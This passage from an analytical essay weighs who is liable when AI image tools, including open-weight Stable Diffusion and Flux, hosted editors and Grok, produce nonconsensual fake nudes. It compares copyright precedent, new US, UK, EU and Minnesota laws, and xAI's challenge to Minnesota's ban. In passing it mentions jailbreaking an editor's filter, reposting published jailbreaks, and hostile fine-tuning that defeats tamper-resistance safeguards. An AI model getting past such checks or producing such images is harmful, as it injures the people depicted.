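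Civitai moderated models of children much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for abuse images, and it removed about five to ten models a month. This suggests that it could also have acted against models of adults, especially since a single user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. In May 2025 it banned all models of real people, under pressure from payment companies.

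### Does giving up control reduce responsibility?

Stability can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. It can fairly argue that this makes it less responsible than B for each new picture, because nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible. Stability also made its decision only once, whereas B decides every day to keep fulfilling requests.

But Stability also chose to give up control, knowing that it couldn't reverse the decision. A driver who removes a car's brakes can't excuse a crash by saying that the car had no brakes. The developer's responsibility therefore depends on what it could foresee when it released the model.

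On this view, later developers have less of an excuse than earlier ones. When Black Forest Labs released its open model Flux in August 2024, altered versions of Stable Diffusion had been public for almost two years. People soon adapted Flux in the same way. In a sample Hawkins and colleagues labeled by hand, 29 percent of the Flux models depicted real people, compared with 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion models. A developer that has watched people misuse one open model and then releases another with the same weakness is closer to facilitating misuse than to permitting it, though these figures don't show that Black Forest Labs wanted Flux to be used this way.

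An open release can't be undone, so precautions taken beforehand are also worth more. Suppose a flaw leads to a thousand fake nudes a month. A developer that runs its own service and fixes the flaw after three months allows 3,000. If people use an open model with the same flaw for five years, they will make 60,000, so a filter that stops them is worth twenty times as much in the open model.

However, precautions are less reliable when people can alter the model. Casper says that carefully selecting training data can make a model about ten times more resistant to tampering, but that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A determined person can still defeat them. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and people still misuse its model, it deserves much less blame than a developer that took none.

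### The case for openness

A fair judgment has to include the large benefits of open weights. Artists and small businesses can adapt a model without asking its developer, and a hospital can edit patients' photographs without sending them to another company. Researchers can examine the model directly, and users keep it even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices. In the hand-labeled sample, about 90 percent of the Stable Diffusion models and 69 percent of the Flux models showed no sign of being meant for sexual content or pictures of real people.

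These benefits are a good reason to release image models, but they don't excuse every choice about what to release. Most of them would remain if a developer removed abusive images from its training data. Filtering out all nudity makes a model less useful for art and medicine, so the developer has a better argument for keeping it. It would also be unfair to expect the developer of an open model to prevent every misuse, because that would amount to banning open models.

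### Licenses that forbid misuse

A developer that can't watch its users can still forbid misuse in a license. The original license for Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibits using the model to exploit or harm minors, and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions.

Such terms are some evidence that the developer didn't want the misuse, but their practical value depends on enforcement. B can enforce its terms by closing E's account. A developer of open weights first has to find the person breaking the license, who may be working offline and alone.

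An app sold to the public is much easier to find. If Stability learned that a well-known undressing app was running on its model in breach of the license, it could threaten to sue. If it ignored the app, it would be choosing not to use the control it still had. A developer could also demand an indemnity from a deployer, like the one in the xAI terms that Techdirt quoted, but that would not prevent any pictures from being made.

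### Does continuing control bring a duty to police?

The Supreme Court required the same proof of intent in Cox's case as in Sony's, even though Cox ran a continuing service and might have been expected to have a greater duty to prevent misuse than Sony, which sold each Betamax once. Lyons (2026) points out in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* that *Sony*'s protection therefore extends to companies that could in theory monitor their customers.

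For contributory copyright claims, then, B doesn't have to stop E just because it can, even if B knows that E's customers are infringing. Stability is in the same position with its downloaded models.

*Cox* avoids one bad incentive by excusing both kinds of developer. If developers had a duty only while they controlled a model, they could escape responsibility by publishing its weights, even when keeping control would be safer. Holding developers responsible for what they could foresee at release would also avoid this incentive, without excusing B for ignoring what it can see now. That is the better moral rule, because B can prevent a particular picture with little effort.

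Lyons takes the opposite view. He thinks *Cox* reflects a broader principle that responsibility should generally rest with the person who directly causes the harm, and he worries that large damages for other people's misconduct would discourage useful inventions. But he acknowledges that the decision covers only contributory copyright claims. Control still matters for vicarious infringement. It also matters in negligence cases because it makes precautions easier to take, so a company with control can more easily be found negligent for doing nothing.

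The European directive gives control more weight. A company can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defense if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was still within its control. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption could protect a hobbyist who shares an altered model for free, but probably not a company that releases one to attract paying customers.

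## Where do new laws on nudification tools draw the line?

Under general liability law, the colleague in the photograph may have no good claim against the company whose editing tool made the picture. Laws on nudification can fill this gap, and several legislatures have passed or started writing them, partly because of the Grok pictures. These legislatures differ widely on which companies to hold responsible for what a user requested.

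### Laws that miss the toolmaker

The federal Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, even if software generated it. Platforms that host users' posts must also remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. They had a year to prepare, so this duty was not yet enforceable when 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January 2026, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

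The user who posts the fake nude in the work chat group may be committing a federal crime, but company B probably isn't, because it only delivers the picture to the user. The case is less clear for Grok, whose account on X posted its pictures publicly, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that Grok's developer knew what it was publishing.

In England and Wales, it has been an offense since February 2026 to intentionally create a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The user can therefore be guilty before sharing anything. But B's managers have never heard of the colleague, so it would be hard to show that they intended to create the picture.

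In February 2026, Minnesota legislators heard from three women whose pictures the same man had nudified. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had been her friend for more than 20 years and had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. She said he had done the same to over 80 other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that laws against sharing such pictures are too weak because someone must first find the picture, and prosecutors must then identify its maker and be able to bring them to court. The office cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them.

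### Purpose, knowledge and precautions

The narrowest way to cover toolmakers is to ban only tools built for the misuse. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. The word "adapted" would cover a general image model that an offender had fine-tuned on abusive pictures, without making the original developer a criminal. In January 2026 ministers promised a similar offense for companies that supply tools designed to make fake intimate pictures of adults.

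California relies more on knowledge. Under AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, victims can sue people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, the making and sharing of fake sexual pictures. Including recklessness matters because ordinary aiding and abetting requires an intent to help. If a supplier receives evidence that its service is keeping a fake-pornography site running and doesn't stop providing it within 30 days, a court presumes that the supplier is breaking the law. After such a notice, B could not keep selling model access to company E's undressing app and claim that it had never looked into what E does.

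A third approach depends on a company's precautions. At the end of July 2026 the European Union was "all set to ban AI nudifiers", according to Indicator's *Musk sues Minnesota over synthetic nudes law*. The version that the European Parliament backed in March, as an amendment to the AI Act, exempted systems with effective safety measures. Under that version, a good filter would protect a company, but proving that its tool had a general purpose or that it didn't know about a particular picture would not. If a filter counts as effective when it stops nearly all requests, A would be exempt, but if a single failure makes it ineffective, no company would be.

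### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law is broader than any of these. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* calls it the first outright state ban on the technology, but notes that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools. The Minnesota Senate passed the ban unanimously, and only one House member voted against it.

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, and must not nudify one for a user. To *nudify* means to alter or generate a picture of an identifiable individual so that it shows an intimate part the original photo did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. The ban does not require that the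 company knew about this use, was careless or designed its product for it.

The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages. The colleague could recover for humiliation without proving that the company was negligent, which would help her a great deal. The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

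A separate sentence forbids anyone to advertise or promote a service that nudifies. This is a rule against inducement, but it also covers advertisements that don't mention nudity, so C's slogan about refusing nothing would probably break it. Read literally, the rule would also forbid an ordinary advertisement for A's editor if the editor sometimes produces fake nudes.

The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as a person's substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill in controlling the output. Legislators presumably wrote the exemption for programs such as Photoshop, in which someone has to paint or assemble the fake by hand. But if only an expert can jailbreak A's filter, A could argue that its editor also requires technical skill to nudify anyone. The argument would fail once someone posted the jailbreak on a public forum, because pasting another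 person's prompt takes no individual skill.

How these laws apply to open models is less clear. The word "download" seems to cover a hosting site that offers an add-on for undressing people. Stability might still count as the owner of the copies of Stable Diffusion on users' computers, though it could argue that it is exempt because running a model at home takes expertise. That argument is weak because the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, not in installing a program.

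### Which companies does each law cover?

The table applies these laws to the four companies, assuming that the user shares the fake nude and that each company only makes it. The laws that cover the fewest kinds of company come first.

| Law | Least involvement that makes a toolmaker liable | A: filter misses the request | B: knows and changes nothing | C: advertises no refusals | D: sells an undressing mode |
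|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | None, because it covers publishing and removal | No | No | No | No |
| British offense promised in January 2026 | Designing for misuse | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| California's AB 621 | Facilitating, knowingly or recklessly | No, unless it ignored a known gap | Probably | Probably, if it ignored an obvious risk | Yes |
| EU ban, in the Parliament's March version | Permitting without effective safeguards | Depends on the filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
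| Minnesota's law | Permitting, even with good safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, and for the slogan too | Yes |

B's liability varies the most from one law to another. Under copyright law, B is now not liable merely for knowing that its users infringe, and a British ban on tools designed for nudification would not cover it because most of its customers want something else. In California, B would be liable mainly because of what it knows. A's liability also varies, but only Minnesota's law would make A liable even after it had done everything that anyone could reasonably expect.

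### Is a nudification tool speech?

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech according to its content and covers too much lawful speech.

The state's first reply is that xAI isn't speaking. It says Grok Imagine is a tool and the law regulates what that tool can do. It cites a federal appeals court that compared selling programs for breaking digital locks to selling lock picks to bookstore burglars, which has little to do with anyone's right to read the books.

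The comparison with lock picks is weak in one respect, because a lock pick works the same way whatever is behind the door, while Minnesota's law applies only if the finished picture shows certain parts of the body. A law that banned printing presses from printing nudes would be hard to describe as a regulation of machinery. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which had supported an earlier version of the bill, now says that even creating nudification technology is protected, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

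The state also argues that xAI can't sue on behalf of its users, because xAI forbids them to nudify people and has sued some users it accuses of trying. But this argument leaves out the users xAI wants to keep serving. xAI told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing, and anyone whose innocent edits would be blocked by the new limits has the same interest in the case as xAI.

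### Does the ban cover too much?

xAI has a strong argument about overbreadth, the objection that a law prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may lawfully prohibit. The law makes no exception for consent, so it would cover a woman who uses an editor to undress a picture of herself. It also covers some pictures that contain no nudity. "Intimate part" has the same meaning as in Minnesota's sexual-assault statute, which includes the breasts and inner thighs. The state accepts that the ban would cover a picture that replaced a clothed person's outfit with a Speedo, because that person had not chosen to show so much of their body.

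The state's answer on consent is that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for most people, but not for a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, because she can't photograph a result that doesn't exist yet. Her surgeon might have the skill to draw it by hand, but the ban would cover a tool that drew it automatically.

xAI's example of satire is a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. The state says that the law exempts satire because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. It adds that a satirist could use Photoshop instead. But a picture can be realistic and still be an obvious joke, as when the politician appears in a boxing ring with somebody else's muscles. All Rise News points out that the comparable federal law makes an exception for matters of public concern and that Minnesota's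 law does not.

The state's best argument is that xAI has offered a few examples without saying how many lawful pictures the ban would affect. A court should strike down a whole law for overbreadth only if its unconstitutional applications greatly outnumber its legitimate ones. The legitimate ones include banning fake sexual pictures of children, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The state also cites xAI's many reports to child-protection authorities and the 244 arrests that xAI counts for 2026. These figures show a serious problem, but they don't show how many of the reports involved nudification or how many lawful edits Grok made in the same period.

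Minnesota could have written a narrower law. In 2020 the state's highest court upheld a statute against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that the court explained in detail what such a law needs, and that the legislature ignored the ruling. In its brief, the state overstates the same ruling by citing it as proof that the Constitution doesn't protect such pictures at all. The court treated the statute as a restriction on protected speech and upheld it anyway.

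The law professor James Grimmelmann told Indicator that Minnesota could plausibly argue that it needed a ban this general to prevent misuse. But later that day he wrote, "the more I read, the more I think xAI has strong arguments."

### Can a state punish a developer that didn't know?

The ban also applies whether or not a company knew what its users were doing. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) suggests that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

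First Amendment cases such as *Smith v. California* (1959) are relevant to these laws. A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books on their shelves even if they didn't know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck it down because booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and customers would lose access to many lawful ones.

A developer facing Minnesota's penalties has a similar reason to be too cautious. Suppose that 20 of the fake nudes that get past A's filter in a year fall under Minnesota's law. At the maximum rate, A would owe $10 million. If each picture does $10,000 of harm, as in the earlier example about filters, they do only $200,000 of harm in total. A filter that let through two of these pictures instead of 20 would save A up to $9 million in penalties, even if it also blocked thousands of swimwear catalogs. A court could set the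 penalties much lower, but A can't count on that when it chooses a filter.

The state answers that xAI clearly knows how to find and count illegal uses of Grok, so it can't choose not to look. This may be fair to xAI, but the law also applies to a company that looks carefully and misses something. A better answer would be that the bookseller comparison doesn't quite fit, because no bookseller can read everything in the shop, whereas A's software can inspect each picture before delivering it. That makes it more reasonable to require some checking, but it doesn't justify punishing A when a good check fails.

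Minnesota also quotes *Grokster*, in which the Supreme Court said that suing the distributor may be the only practical way to stop mass infringement. But the state leaves out the Court's requirement to prove that the distributor had encouraged the infringement.

The state has a more convincing reply to xAI's suggestion that the state should rely on existing laws against sharing. It compares relying on those laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing a leak, and argues that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the tool makes the picture and delivers it to the user. If so, a law requiring the picture's removal can't prevent that injury.

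### What have the courts decided?

So far the courts have ruled mainly on timing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes two rulings by Judge Donovan Frank. On July 31 he refused to block the law temporarily, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On September 4 he refused to suspend it for the rest of the case, because xAI had been slow to act and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, but he found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

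The US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI in August, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). xAI appealed on the day of the September ruling, denying that it had delayed and saying that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

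Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts normally consider an appeal's chances before pausing a law, so the order is an encouraging sign for xAI. But it is weak evidence about the First Amendment question, because the judges may have been more concerned about the size of the penalties.

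Section 230 plays little part in the case at this stage. xAI's complaint is based on the First Amendment, and the nudification law states that it doesn't change anyone's protection under Section 230. A company could still raise Section 230 as a defense if the state or a victim sued it over a particular picture.

Invoking Section 230 before a state tries to enforce its law might not work. X, the social network, tried this in a separate challenge to Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes, but in December 2025 a federal judge ruled that it had no standing to bring that claim until the state tried to enforce the ban, according to FindLaw.

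### Purpose or capability?

A law that covers only tools designed for nudification is easy to evade. D could rename its app a portrait studio, add many harmless filters and move the undressing mode to a submenu. Most customers might then use the app for holiday pictures, which would let D argue that the app has a general purpose. Courts could respond by judging each feature separately, as the judge did with NVIDIA's download scripts. That would cover D's undressing mode but not B, which has no such separate feature.

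By contrast, a law that covers any tool capable of nudification is too broad, because almost every good image editor can draw a realistic body. Such a law would cover a medical illustrator's software along with D's app. Minnesota exempts tools that require technical skill, but fewer editors will qualify as they become easier to use. If Photoshop lets people nudify a photo by typing a sentence, it loses the exemption even though its purpose hasn't changed.

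A knowledge test avoids both problems but gives companies a reason not to check for misuse. California's notice rule partly addresses this for suppliers, since a complaint with evidence starts the 30-day period. The rule is less useful to someone like Guistolise, who didn't know about the pictures and so couldn't complain while the man was making them.

A reasonable-measures test seems the best of the four for an image editor that runs on a company's own servers. B would be liable for fulfilling requests that it could easily refuse, and D couldn't escape liability by changing its name. A would have a defense if it checked both prompts and finished pictures and promptly fixed published jailbreaks. The main drawback is that a small company might not learn what a court considers reasonable until someone sues it. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by listing minimum precautions and having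 regulators test editors with photographs of consenting volunteers.

Minnesota could adopt this test by amending its law to add a defense for companies that take reasonable measures and an exception for people who consent to the picture. The law would still cover B, C and D, and it would be much easier to defend against xAI's objections. But the people in the few pictures that still got past A's filter could sue only the user, and only if they could identify that user.
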